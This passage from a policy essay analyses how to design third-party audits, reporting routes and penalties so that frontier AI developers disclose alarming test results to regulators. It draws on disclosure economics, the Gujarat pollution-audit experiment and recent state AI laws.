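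The auditor may also change its behaviour once the compliance team has retained the file. An auditor that sides with its client has no reason to release a result of 6 while the regulator assumes a 5, but releasing it helps the client once the regulator raises its estimate to 7.5. Buhai proves that, under certain conditions, when one holder retains a file, the other would keep a smaller range of results sealed.

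All of this depends on outsiders knowing that a review took place. Otherwise, the compliance team might be silent only because it hasn't opened the file, which is one reason to publish review schedules. The regulator must also be sure that the copies match, because a developer could give the auditor the log from an earlier, better run.

*Verifiable Communication on Networks* (Gieczewski, 2021) suggests that a rule should distribute copies of the evidence at the start, rather than leaving the developer's staff to decide whom to tell. In its model, people can't lie but can pretend to know nothing, and anyone who receives evidence can pass it on. Unless many people have the evidence at the start, some never learn it, and extreme facts are less likely to reach everybody than moderate ones. People who think ahead also stop talking to those who disagree with them, because they worry about who will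 hear the information next. A compliance officer might discuss an alarming test with a sympathetic colleague, but not with an auditor who would take it further.

### Too few routes, or too many

Buhai shows why developers and auditors may not set up a second route themselves, even though it is useful. Suppose a new auditor's route would be worth 2 if it carried a separate record of its own. This includes assignment effects, which are the future work the new auditor gains and the existing one loses. Sharing the same record adds 3, because the regulator can then learn from each holder's retention. The route costs 4 to set up and run.

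$$2 - 4 = -2, \qquad 2 + 3 - 4 = 1.$$

The route is worth building, but only because the record is shared. This holds whenever the cost is between the separate value (2) and the total value (5). If the cost is above 5, the regulator should not build the route, even if it counts every benefit.

The benefit of 3 goes mostly to the regulator and the public, while the developer and the auditor bear most of the cost. The developer has to transfer the files securely and put up with closer scrutiny, and the auditor has to pay people to review them. They would spend 4 to create something worth at most 2 to them, so they don't build it.

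Another obstacle is that the route works only if the developer gives the auditor a copy and the auditor can report to the regulator. Paying for either link alone achieves nothing, so parties that negotiate one contract at a time may never start, even if having both links would be worthwhile. A mandate should therefore create them together.

The links that exist today are mostly voluntary. METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI models, does some of its work in partnership with developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. One purpose is to try out arrangements for outside evaluators, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Developers will sometimes grant access through such partnerships, but a developer that expects bad results can decline.

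There can also be too many routes. The first auditor to report gets the credit, which attracts others even when the evidence would have come out anyway. Suppose several auditors have copies of the same file, and each reviews it every 7 days on average. The average wait for the first report is 7 days with one auditor, 3.5 with two, 2.3 with three and 1.75 with four. Suppose also that each auditor costs 1, that hearing a day earlier is worth 1 to the public, and that the credit for being first is worth 6.

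The third auditor saves about 1.2 days, just enough to justify its cost, but the fourth saves only 0.6. The fourth will still want to join, because a one-in-four chance of the credit is worth 1.5 to it, and auditors have a reason to keep joining until there are six. The last three hope to gain mostly by taking credit from the others, and the developer has to secure six copies of a sensitive file.

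A race can also lead auditors to skip checks because they fear being blamed for staying silent. In Buhai's account, when a new auditor publishes first, the public may take the existing auditor's silence as suppression of the evidence, even if that auditor was only waiting for its next review. Each auditor may instead delay because it expects another to report. Buhai doesn't determine which effect is stronger when routes overlap. A regulator could limit both by appointing two or three auditors for each developer, requiring each to report, and crediting everyone who reports within a few days of the first.

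### Mandates for access, copies and contracts

A direct reporting right should let the auditor get test logs from the staff who ran the tests and send its findings to the regulator without anyone's approval. A duty to report would be better, because an auditor that chooses to report a client may lose that client. If the auditor had to report, it can at least say that any other auditor would have done the same. The compliance team should keep its own route to the regulator, since it may know of problems that the auditor wasn't looking for. Each finding needs a reference number so that officials don't mistake two reports of one failed test for two failures.

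Under a duplicate custody rule, the developer would deposit a certified copy of every registered test log with the auditor on the day of the test. The register would name both holders and record each handover. This would also stop a developer from secretly editing its logs. But a second copy gives thieves another target, and some logs will contain instructions for attacks or hints about the developer's lead over its rivals. The auditor could examine those logs on the developer's premises while a neutral registrar keeps an encrypted copy.

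Neither mandate will work if the auditor's contract forbids it to disclose its findings. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI had given it access to the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. But METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and because it had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post.

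OpenAI doesn't seem to have used such reviews to hide bad findings. After METR published an earlier report, on GPT-5, METR staff member Sato listed the redactions, which were details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato wrote that the redactions hadn't affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that review was reasonable for a public post that wasn't meant as a formal oversight document. A report to a regulator is a formal oversight document, so by the same reasoning it shouldn't need the developer's approval.

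A limit on gag clauses could set different rules for reports to the regulator and reports to the public. The regulator would receive the evaluator's full report, and no contract could prevent or delay this. Before the evaluator published a public version, the developer would have perhaps five working days to request redactions on grounds listed in the law, such as security. If the developer made no request by then, the evaluator could publish. The regulator could compare the two versions to see whether the developer had removed secret information or merely embarrassing findings. Employees who bypass the reporting chain would need separate whistleblower protection, because a rule about auditors' contracts would not stop a developer from firing its own staff.

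## Choosing, paying and checking the auditors

An auditor with its own copy of the test logs and its own route to the regulator may still fail to report a dangerous result, because it may lose its client by reporting it. A rule must therefore specify who selects the auditor, who pays it, who decides whether it is qualified and who checks its findings. A field experiment on pollution audits in India tested new arrangements for most of these. It provides better evidence than any yet available on AI audits, although parts of it would be hard to repeat with AI.

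### What an honest report costs the auditor

People who defend audits paid for by the client often say that lying would ruin an auditor. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on several audit bills, gives the example of Arthur Andersen in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The accounting firm signed off on the books of Enron, an energy company, and collapsed as a result.

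How well this threat works depends on how many clients the auditor has. Suppose it has $N$ clients, all worth the same to it. If it writes an honest bad report about one of them, it loses that client and keeps $N-1$. If it writes a false clean report, it keeps them all unless someone exposes it, which happens with probability $q$ and costs it every client. It therefore expects to keep $(1-q)N$ clients by lying, and lying pays whenever

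$$q < \frac{1}{N}.$$

An auditor with 50 clients will stay honest if the chance of exposure is above 2 percent. An auditor with three clients will stay honest only if the chance is above 33 percent. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a specialist AI auditor is much closer to the second case, and its reputation protects the public less than an accounting firm's does. (Andersen had plenty of clients and signed anyway.)

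The formula assumes that auditors care only about keeping clients. Some AI evaluators are nonprofits with other income and a sense of mission, and they would presumably resist pressure from developers for longer. But they still need access to the models, which only the developer can give. If someone else assigned clients and guaranteed access, an auditor would lose neither by reporting honestly, and even a small chance of exposure would deter a false report.

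Even honest auditors can reveal very little. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies certifiers that learn a seller's private information and then choose what to tell buyers. In some settings, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard.

The earlier example, with safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, shows why. Suppose first that the only certifier publishes exact scores and charges a fee $f$. The fee acts as a disclosure cost, so developers scoring below $2f$ don't seek certification. The certifier earns the most by charging 0.25. Half of the developers pay that fee, so it earns an average of 0.125 per developer, counting those that don't pay.

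Now suppose the certifier gives every developer who pays the same certificate, which shows only that the model isn't the worst possible. If outsiders expect every developer to have a certificate, they assume a developer without one scores 0. They assume a developer with one is average, at 0.5, so the certifier can charge almost 0.5 and every developer will pay. The certifier earns about four times as much while revealing almost nothing. A developer with a score of 0.9 would like to prove it but can't buy a certificate that does.

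A single official AI auditor could end up in the same position, issuing a bare "pass" that every developer needs but that gives the regulator no information. But a monopoly doesn't always make passing easy. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that, to maximise revenue, monopoly certifiers set a higher standard than the market otherwise would but test less.

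Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn. That result concerns how much certifiers choose to reveal, and it offers little reassurance if they can lie, because clients can then shop for the most lenient auditor, and competition makes this easier. A safer way to prevent certificates that reveal little is for the law to specify what a report must contain, including the result of each test, so that auditors can't report only a verdict.

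### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the most polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors needed relevant degrees and fresh certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

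Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants in the two largest cities and changed the rules for them in 2009 and 2010. The other 240 plants carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to use it.
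2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

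The colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. The results for particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys) show how the old system worked.

| Share of particulate readings just below the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants in the new system | 39% | 14% |

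Auditors under the old system reported 7 percent of plants as over the particulate limit, while the re-checks found 59 percent over it. The auditors seem to have written down numbers that were legal but not low enough to attract attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29 percent of readings as legal. The new system cut this false reporting by about 80 percent, and the table shows what remained.

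Duflo and colleagues ruled out better auditors as the cause of the improvement by comparing how the same firms reported under each system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them.

The plants also cut their average pollution concentrations by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The share of plants within the legal limits hardly changed. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings nearly halves the estimated effect.

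Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts only as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect, because the pollution that auditors reported under the new system fell through the first year, then jumped just when the bonus began. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor can keep the higher pay without auditing more carefully, and re-checks alone do little if plants can still reward a lenient auditor with more work.

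The most worrying result for a rule about withheld evidence is that the new system did not significantly change the share of plants that submitted no audit. About 30 percent submitted none, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for it. The system did make the submitted reports more truthful.

In a second experiment, run alongside the first, government inspectors visited some plants more often. The researchers' fuller account, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, gives preliminary results. Inspections rose from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year and officials issued more citations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers think this was because there were still several steps between an inspection and a sanction. More visits alone may therefore achieve little.

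The new audits cost about $400 more per plant each year, plus $180 for the re-checks. The researchers valued the cleaner air and water at about $7,275 per plant, but thought the estimate so uncertain that the audits might have had no net benefit. The regulator was convinced enough to reform its audits in 2015, and software now assigns auditors at random across the state.

### What carries over to AI

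The most useful lesson is that the same auditor can behave quite differently when its client can't choose or dismiss it, so a regulator doesn't need to find unusually brave auditors. Gujarat's old rules also show that certification, rotation and the threat of being struck off can all fail when the client picks and pays the auditor. This matters because some of the new AI laws begin with certification.

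Re-checking an AI audit is harder than re-checking a pollution audit in Gujarat, where everyone measured the same pollutants in the same way and compared them with a fixed limit. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it remains "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. If two teams disagree about a model, one may have cheated or written better prompts, or the developer may have updated the model between the two tests. An accuracy bonus could then punish an auditor for finding a fault that the second team missed.

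The regulator can avoid part of this problem by having the developer store a copy of each audited model. The second team would repeat the auditor's logged runs on that copy, which would show whether the auditor reported them truthfully. Whether the auditor chose good tests is a matter of judgement, and the auditor's pay shouldn't depend on a formula that scores those choices.

Re-checking only a sample of audits also works poorly when there are few of them. If five developers each have one audit a year, re-checking 20 percent means re-checking one. Repeating some of the tests from every audit would be better. If 29 percent of the results were false, as in Gujarat, repeating ten of them would expose at least one false result 97 percent of the time. But if only one result out of 50 were false, ten repeats would miss it four times in five, and a developer may need only one false result. The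 second team should therefore repeat some tests at random and also every test on which the launch depends.

Assigning auditors by lottery is a weaker safeguard when few auditors qualify. With three qualified auditors, each developer would draw the same one every third year on average, and it could stay on good terms with all three by hiring them for other work in between. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people observe a cooling-off period before moving between audit firms and the AI industry. Banning auditors from other paid work for the same developer would also help, though it would shrink an already small market.

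The lottery might also assign an expert on biological weapons to examine a model's hacking ability. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract when they lack expertise. A regulator could choose the lead auditor by lottery and let it hire specialists with money from the central fund.

The effect might be smaller for AI than it was in Gujarat, for two reasons. First, Gujarat's pollution regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study, so plants had reason to fear a truthful report. A regulator with weaker powers might get better reports without improving behaviour. Second, Duflo and colleagues speculated that their reform would matter less for the largest plants, because those plants' auditors are mostly nonprofits and care more about their reputations. Some AI evaluators fit that description.

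### Paying auditors only when they find something

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses a model to show how paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can prevent a lasting market for good audits. The paper calls these bounties "adversarial incentives". A government with a small budget might prefer them because they seem efficient, since they reward only the auditors whose methods work.

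In the model, an auditor chooses to be thorough or cursory. A thorough auditor detects 60 percent of unsafe companies but loses 1 on each company it audits, because good tools and staff are expensive. A cursory auditor detects none and breaks even. Companies know which kind of auditor they have when they decide how safely to behave, but the government can't tell the two kinds apart. Some companies are always safe, some are always unsafe, and the rest are safe only when their auditor is thorough.

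Suppose the government can spend 1.2 per company. It could pay this as a bounty, or it could use what Bova calls "vigilant incentives", paying every auditor 1.2 and taking the money back if it later learns that the auditor missed an unsafe company. The table shows what an auditor ends up with.

| How companies behave | Bounty: thorough auditor | Bounty: cursory auditor | Vigilant: thorough auditor | Vigilant: cursory auditor |
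|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a cursory auditor does better than a thorough one in every row. A larger bounty would change only the middle row. If it were 5, a thorough auditor would earn $-1 + 0.6 \times 5 = 2$ from companies that were always unsafe. But companies that expect a thorough auditor have a reason to be safe. The auditor then finds nothing, earns no bounty and loses 1, so it stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again.

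Vigilant incentives pay for the deterrent. In the bottom row, a thorough auditor keeps its money because its clients are safe, while a cursory one has to give it back. The payment $g$ has to satisfy

$$g > \frac{r_l - r_h}{1-p_l^2},$$

where $r_h$ and $r_l$ are the profits of thorough and cursory auditors without government money, and $p_l$ is the chance that a cursory auditor detects an unsafe company. With the numbers above, $g$ must exceed 1. If cursory auditors caught half of the unsafe companies, it would have to exceed 1.33.

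The remedy isn't perfect even in the model. When companies are always safe, cursory auditors earn more than thorough ones, so auditors can become less thorough and let unsafe behaviour return. If the payment is too high, auditors will keep slowing companies down even where the risk is too small to justify it. The benefits were also weaker in a simulation with about 10 AI companies than in one with 50, which is discouraging because there are even fewer frontier developers.

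A more basic difficulty is that the government has to find out what the auditor missed, even though it hired the auditor because it couldn't find faults itself. An auditor that has missed a fault would also lose money if the fault were discovered, so it would have the same reason as the developer to keep a later incident quiet. A rule could weaken that incentive by letting an auditor keep its fee if it corrects its own finding before anyone else does.

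The pay system in Gujarat comes close to vigilant incentives and avoids some of these problems. It paid every auditor but gave less to the less accurate ones, and re-checks revealed mistakes without the need to wait for a disaster. It also rewarded accuracy instead of high readings. Bova warns that bounties could tempt auditors to invent or exaggerate faults, and that a reputation system which ranks auditors by the faults they catch would in effect be a bounty.

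### Moving faults to where auditors can't look

Even a well-paid auditor can examine only some things closely. Developers have good reasons to restrict what auditors see, such as protecting trade secrets and users' privacy, but with each restriction they learn where auditors are less likely to find a fault.

*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this for one kind of restriction, differential privacy, which adds random noise to published statistics so that they reveal little about any one person in the data. The auditor must divide a limited "privacy budget" among the statistics, and a larger share makes a statistic less noisy. It must also divide its staff time for following up suspicious results. The developer sees both decisions and then chooses where to reduce harm.

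For each type of harm $j$, let $\eta_j$ be how observable it is, meaning the auditor's share of follow-up effort multiplied by how informative the statistic is. If the developer puts effort $m_j$ into reducing that harm, the harm left over is $g_j(m_j)$ and the effort costs $c_j(m_j)$. The developer minimises

$$\sum_j \big[\eta_j\, g_j(m_j) + c_j(m_j)\big].$$

Society cares about all the remaining harm, but the developer counts it only in proportion to $\eta_j$. If the auditor can't observe a type of harm at all, the developer does nothing about it.

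Burnat and Davidson's worked example has three types of harm. Each starts at 1, and the first matters three times as much to society as either of the others.

| | Auditor treats all three equally | Auditor concentrates on the first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of follow-up effort | 33%, 33%, 33% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| Privacy budget | 1, 1, 1 | 2.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Harm left over | 0.84, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.69, 0.95, 0.95 |
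| Total harm, weighted by importance | 4.19 | 3.97 |

When the auditor concentrates on the first harm, the developer does too and almost stops working on the others. The weighted total falls by about 5 percent, but the unweighted total rises by about 3 percent. An auditor that knows which harms matter most can therefore use this reaction to steer the developer's effort towards them, but one with the wrong weights will steer it away from them.

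Burnat and Davidson prove that the developer's reaction does harm only under particular conditions. They use synthetic numbers and don't suggest that anyone audits AI this way yet. The underlying problem is probably more general, though. If auditors are allowed to examine the public version of a model but not the one staff use internally, a developer under pressure will put its safety work into the public version.

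Neglect of an area the auditor doesn't observe is harder to deal with than a hidden test result, because the developer may have no evidence to hide. In the model, the auditor announces its plan in advance and sticks to it. A real auditor could keep part of its plan secret and choose some areas at random each year, so that the developer couldn't count on any area going unchecked. The contract would have to give the auditor access to every area, even if it checked only a few.

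### How much an audit can vouch for

Two audits with the same conclusion may deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much information an auditor had to accept without verifying it.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
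| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and examine a wider range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The bottom row matters most for a rule about withheld evidence. No audit available today can rule out that the developer has deceived the auditor about something important. A clean AAL-1 report means the auditor found nothing wrong in what it saw, and a developer that left out an alarming log would get the same report. Officials therefore shouldn't relax a reporting deadline just because a developer has passed an audit.

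The level also depends on time. Before a release, outside evaluators have had anywhere from no time to more than 20 business days. In the invented case, the launch is on day 20, so an auditor that needed 20 business days would have had to start eight days before the test that found the evasion. If it started on day 4, when staff first had reason to believe the result, it would have about 12 business days. A shorter audit may still be worth having, but its report should state how long the auditor had and what the audit left out.

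Because audits go out of date quickly, Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true, for example when the developer changes the model.

### Audit duties in law and in proposals

Illinois has gone furthest. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition. Because the duty falls on developers, they will presumably choose and pay their auditors unless officials arrange something else. Letting companies choose and pay their own auditors failed in Gujarat, where auditors also had to be certified. Publication should help a little, because outsiders can notice a missing report.

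California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, as reported in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups to write standards for "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, bans anyone who isn't on it from offering AI audits, and sets standards for auditors' independence and integrity. These laws deal mainly with who may audit. Lawmakers had earlier dropped a clause from SB 53 that would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, and New York's amended law follows SB 53 closely. In Virginia, a legislative commission is studying how to license auditors.

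Two newer proposals would place auditors or evaluators inside AI companies. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported that state lawmakers want to station independent auditors at the firms building the most advanced models. The federal SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would station government evaluators there, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer.

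Government evaluators working on site wouldn't depend on the developer for their pay, and the developer would find it harder to choose what they see. But the government would have to compete with AI companies for the same experts. Evaluators who work alongside the safety team every day for a year may also come to share its view of which results are flukes. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier psychological research suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Evaluators should therefore change companies regularly.

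The auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

| Task | Who should do it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the auditor | Regulator | By lot, from accredited firms with no other business with the developer |
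| Paying | Central fund that charges all developers | Fee fixed in advance and high enough to cover the work |
| Accrediting | Oversight board | Accreditation that the board can withdraw |
| Re-checking | A second team, also paid by the fund | Repeats some tests from every audit on a stored copy of the model |
| Receiving the findings | Regulator and developer together | Full report to both at once, and urgent findings within 72 hours |

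A yearly audit has the same weakness as a quarterly reporting calendar, but worse. The next audit is six months away on average, and in the invented case the chance of it falling between day 4 and day 13 is about 2.5 percent. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic audits with reviews after each major release or incident and automated monitoring in between. The auditor would then read new test logs as they arrived and report any alarming ones within days. The auditor would use the annual audit mainly to check whether the developer had reported everything it should have that year.

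## Setting penalties and protections so that early disclosure pays

A developer has a financial reason to meet a reporting deadline only if missing it costs more than the developer would earn by waiting. California's maximum fine is far too low for that. A much larger fine would help, but it could also discourage testing, and a developer that had already missed a deadline might then never report. Discounts for prompt reports, confidential filing and protection for employees let a regulator achieve the same effect with a smaller fine.

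### How large the fine must be

Let $g$ be the developer's gain from each day of delay, $D$ the number of days, $q$ the chance that the regulator finds out, and $P$ the penalty. Delay pays when

$$gD > qP.$$

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's online archive of AI laws). Suppose that launching on schedule is worth $5 million a day to a developer. If it delays a report by one day, it gains $5 million and risks a $1 million fine, so it comes out ahead even if the fine is certain. After ten days it has gained $50 million, and the fine needed to cancel that gain depends on how often the regulator detects such delays.

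| Chance that the regulator finds out | Fine needed to deter a ten-day delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | $500 million |
| 50% | $100 million |
| 100% | $50 million |

The state could fine a developer for several violations, such as a missing report and a misleading statement about the risk. But it would have to prove 500 violations and win the maximum fine for each to reach $500 million. The fines also apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of them. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company LawAI could identify as large enough. SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but sets no fine for failing to do so.

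Lawmakers have considered higher fines. Late changes to SB 53 cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The vetoed SB 1047 would have capped fines at 10 percent of computing costs for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. For a model with $1 billion in computing costs, a first fine could have reached $100 million, which is enough to deter delay in this example if the regulator catches half of all delays. Before its amendments, New York's RAISE Act allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, both less than the gain from ten days of delay.

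A fixed fine also deters long delays less than short ones. At a 10 percent detection rate, a $500 million fine makes delays shorter than ten days unprofitable, but longer ones are still profitable. A fine for each day of delay avoids this because the penalty grows with the gain. In the example, the daily fine would have to exceed $50 million at 10 percent detection, or $10 million at 50 percent. The regulator could estimate the daily gain from the revenue the model earned while the report was late. A waiting period between the report and the launch would also remove most of the gain.

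### Fines that discourage testing

A developer's own tests leave logs, messages and witnesses, which make the regulator more likely to discover any fault the developer finds. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, describe the same problem with pollution. A disgruntled employee may tell the regulator about an internal audit, or a court may order the company to hand over its files. In several well-publicised cases, companies received large fines after reporting emissions that regulators might never have noticed.

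Suppose the fine for breaking a safety rule is $500 million. The regulator has a 5 percent chance of discovering a breach if the developer never looks for one, and a 20 percent chance if the developer does look. Looking therefore raises the expected fine from $25 million to $100 million. One remedy in Pfaff and Sanchirico's earlier theoretical work is to reduce the fine when the regulator relied on the company's own audit. A reduced fine of $125 million would bring the expected fine back to $25 million. The reduction should apply to the fine for the breach but not to the penalty for hiding it, because otherwise developers would pay less for concealing well-documented results.

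Dahm, González and Porteiro model an agency that investigates whether a firm withheld information and fines it if it did. Stricter enforcement leads the firm to report less selectively, but also to look for less information. The best fine can therefore be below the maximum, even though a larger fine would save money on inspections.

Heavy penalties for withholding bad results can also make silence look better than it should. In the model of *No news is good news* (2016), the risk of lawsuits leads managers to release bad news early, but they publish less of their good news because investors already take silence as a good sign. An AI developer that never ran a test could benefit from the same inference. A regulator that raises the penalty for withholding results should therefore also penalise developers that skip required tests.

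### Damages that work like insurance

If the penalty goes to customers or investors instead of the state, raising it can reduce disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller that must pay damages if someone later discovers that it withheld an estimate of its asset's value. The damages are a multiple of what the buyer overpaid. The seller discloses less often as either the multiple or the chance of being caught rises.

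Buyers know that they may receive damages, so they will pay more for an asset about which the seller has said nothing. This makes silence more profitable. The earlier example of safety scores shows how large the effect can be. With $p$ (the chance that a result exists) and $x$ (the cutoff for publishing) as before, and $\beta$ for the damages multiple, Dye's condition becomes

$$(1-p)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-x\right) = (1-q\beta)\,p\,\frac{x^2}{2},$$

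which is Jung and Kwon's condition with the extra factor $1-q\beta$. The table assumes that 90 percent of developers have a result and that investigators catch 10 percent of those that hide one.

| Damages, as a multiple of the overpayment | Scores the developer withholds |
|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.24 |
| 5 | below 0.30 |
| 9 | below 0.42 |

The result holds only while the multiple is below 10. Above that, the developer expects to lose more in damages than it gains from the overpayment, so the deterrence condition is met. Dye's warning therefore applies to damages too small to deter anyone. Damages are probably that small in most cases, since investors who sue over withheld information seldom recover anything close to their losses, as Dye notes in a 2015 draft of the paper.

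A fine paid to the state doesn't have this effect, because buyers can't expect to receive it. In the same example, a fixed fine with an expected cost of 0.1 on the score scale would shrink the withheld range from the bottom 24 percent to the bottom 15 percent. The results still withheld would be the worst ones, which the developer gains most by hiding, so the fine should rise with the seriousness of the finding. SB 53 ties its fines to severity, but the $1 million cap leaves little room for them to rise.

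When Dye lets the seller improve the asset before selling it, higher damages lead the seller to invest more, because a seller with a better asset is less likely to have something to hide. The table doesn't show this benefit.

The model allows only one decision about disclosure, and it assumes that an investigator who catches the seller learns exactly what the seller withheld. In *Damages and Materiality*, Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024) drop both assumptions. They extend their earlier model, in which managers are either candid or sparing with bad news between mandatory reports. While managers are sparing, Dye's effect remains. But withheld bad news may lead to damages when the next mandatory report comes out. Higher damages therefore make managers switch from sparing to candid earlier, or stay candid for longer.

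For example, suppose that without lawsuits, silence would lower a firm's valuation from 1 to 0.6. In one version of the model, a parameter called the litigation charge sets the level of damages. A charge of 0.2 raises the valuation under silence to $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.68$, and a charge of 0.3 raises it to 0.72. After an increase from 0.2 to 0.3, a sparing firm withholds news between 0.68 and 0.72 that it would previously have published. Over 50 days, the loss of disclosure is $0.04 \times 50 = 2$. If the firm also becomes candid ten days earlier, it publishes everything below 0.68 on those days too, for a gain of 6.8. If it switches only two days earlier, the gain is 1.36 and disclosure falls overall. (The example keeps valuations constant, while in the model they change continuously.)

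Gietzmann and Ostaszewski find that raising damages when they are low usually reduces disclosure, as in Dye's model. In an intermediate range they call the "Goldilocks interval", raising damages increases disclosure. Above that range, managers are candid from the start.

Gietzmann and Ostaszewski also study materiality thresholds, which determine how far a firm's value must fall before shareholders can sue. A higher threshold reduces the compensation investors expect, so it partly reverses the insurance effect. They conclude that a higher threshold also makes managers switch to candour earlier. But when they vary the threshold in their numerical examples, the switching date moves first one way and then the other, and at some thresholds managers may never switch. The model shows that lawmakers should choose damages and thresholds together, but they can't use it to work out specific values.

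The courts in this model compare the firm's reported value with what the market expected just before the report, so they don't need to learn what managers knew. A firm that never received bad news may therefore have to pay because it can't prove its innocence, a drawback that Gietzmann and Ostaszewski acknowledge. An AI developer could avoid this problem if a register of tests showed that it had no result to report. The model also relies on a mandatory report that reveals the firm's value, but a safety report written by the developer may reveal much less.

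Both models suggest that small damages are the worst choice if the money goes to customers or investors. Neither justifies SB 53's very high threshold for catastrophic risk, because only the attorney general can collect the law's fines, so the fines create no insurance effect that a high threshold would offset.

### Discounts for developers that report themselves

Once a developer has missed its disclosure deadline, a large fine can give it a strong reason to stay silent. Suppose it is ten days late, the fine is $500 million and the regulator detects 10 percent of delays. The developer pays $500 million if it reports the delay, but its expected fine is only $50 million if it stays silent.

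The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered discounts for self-reporting since 1995. Its fines have two parts, one that recovers what the company gained from the violation and one that punishes the company. As Pfaff and Sanchirico explain, the EPA waives the whole punitive part if a company finds the violation through systematic audits, reports it within 21 days without prompting, corrects it within 60 days, takes steps to prevent a repeat and cooperates. If the company found the violation another way but meets the other conditions, the EPA cuts the punitive part by 75 percent. It gives no discount for repeated violations, or for any that caused or may cause serious harm.

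With a full waiver of the punitive part, the late developer could report itself and pay $50 million, the amount it gained. It expects to pay the same amount if it stays silent, so even a small rise in the chance of detection would give it a reason to report. A larger discount would let it keep some of the profit from delay. SB 53 has no formal discount of this kind.

The EPA's experience shows that companies may use such a discount mostly for trivial violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared 137 cases from the programme, covering about 3,400 violations, with cases from the agency's standard enforcement between 1994 and 1999.

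| Type of violation | Companies' own reports | Standard enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |

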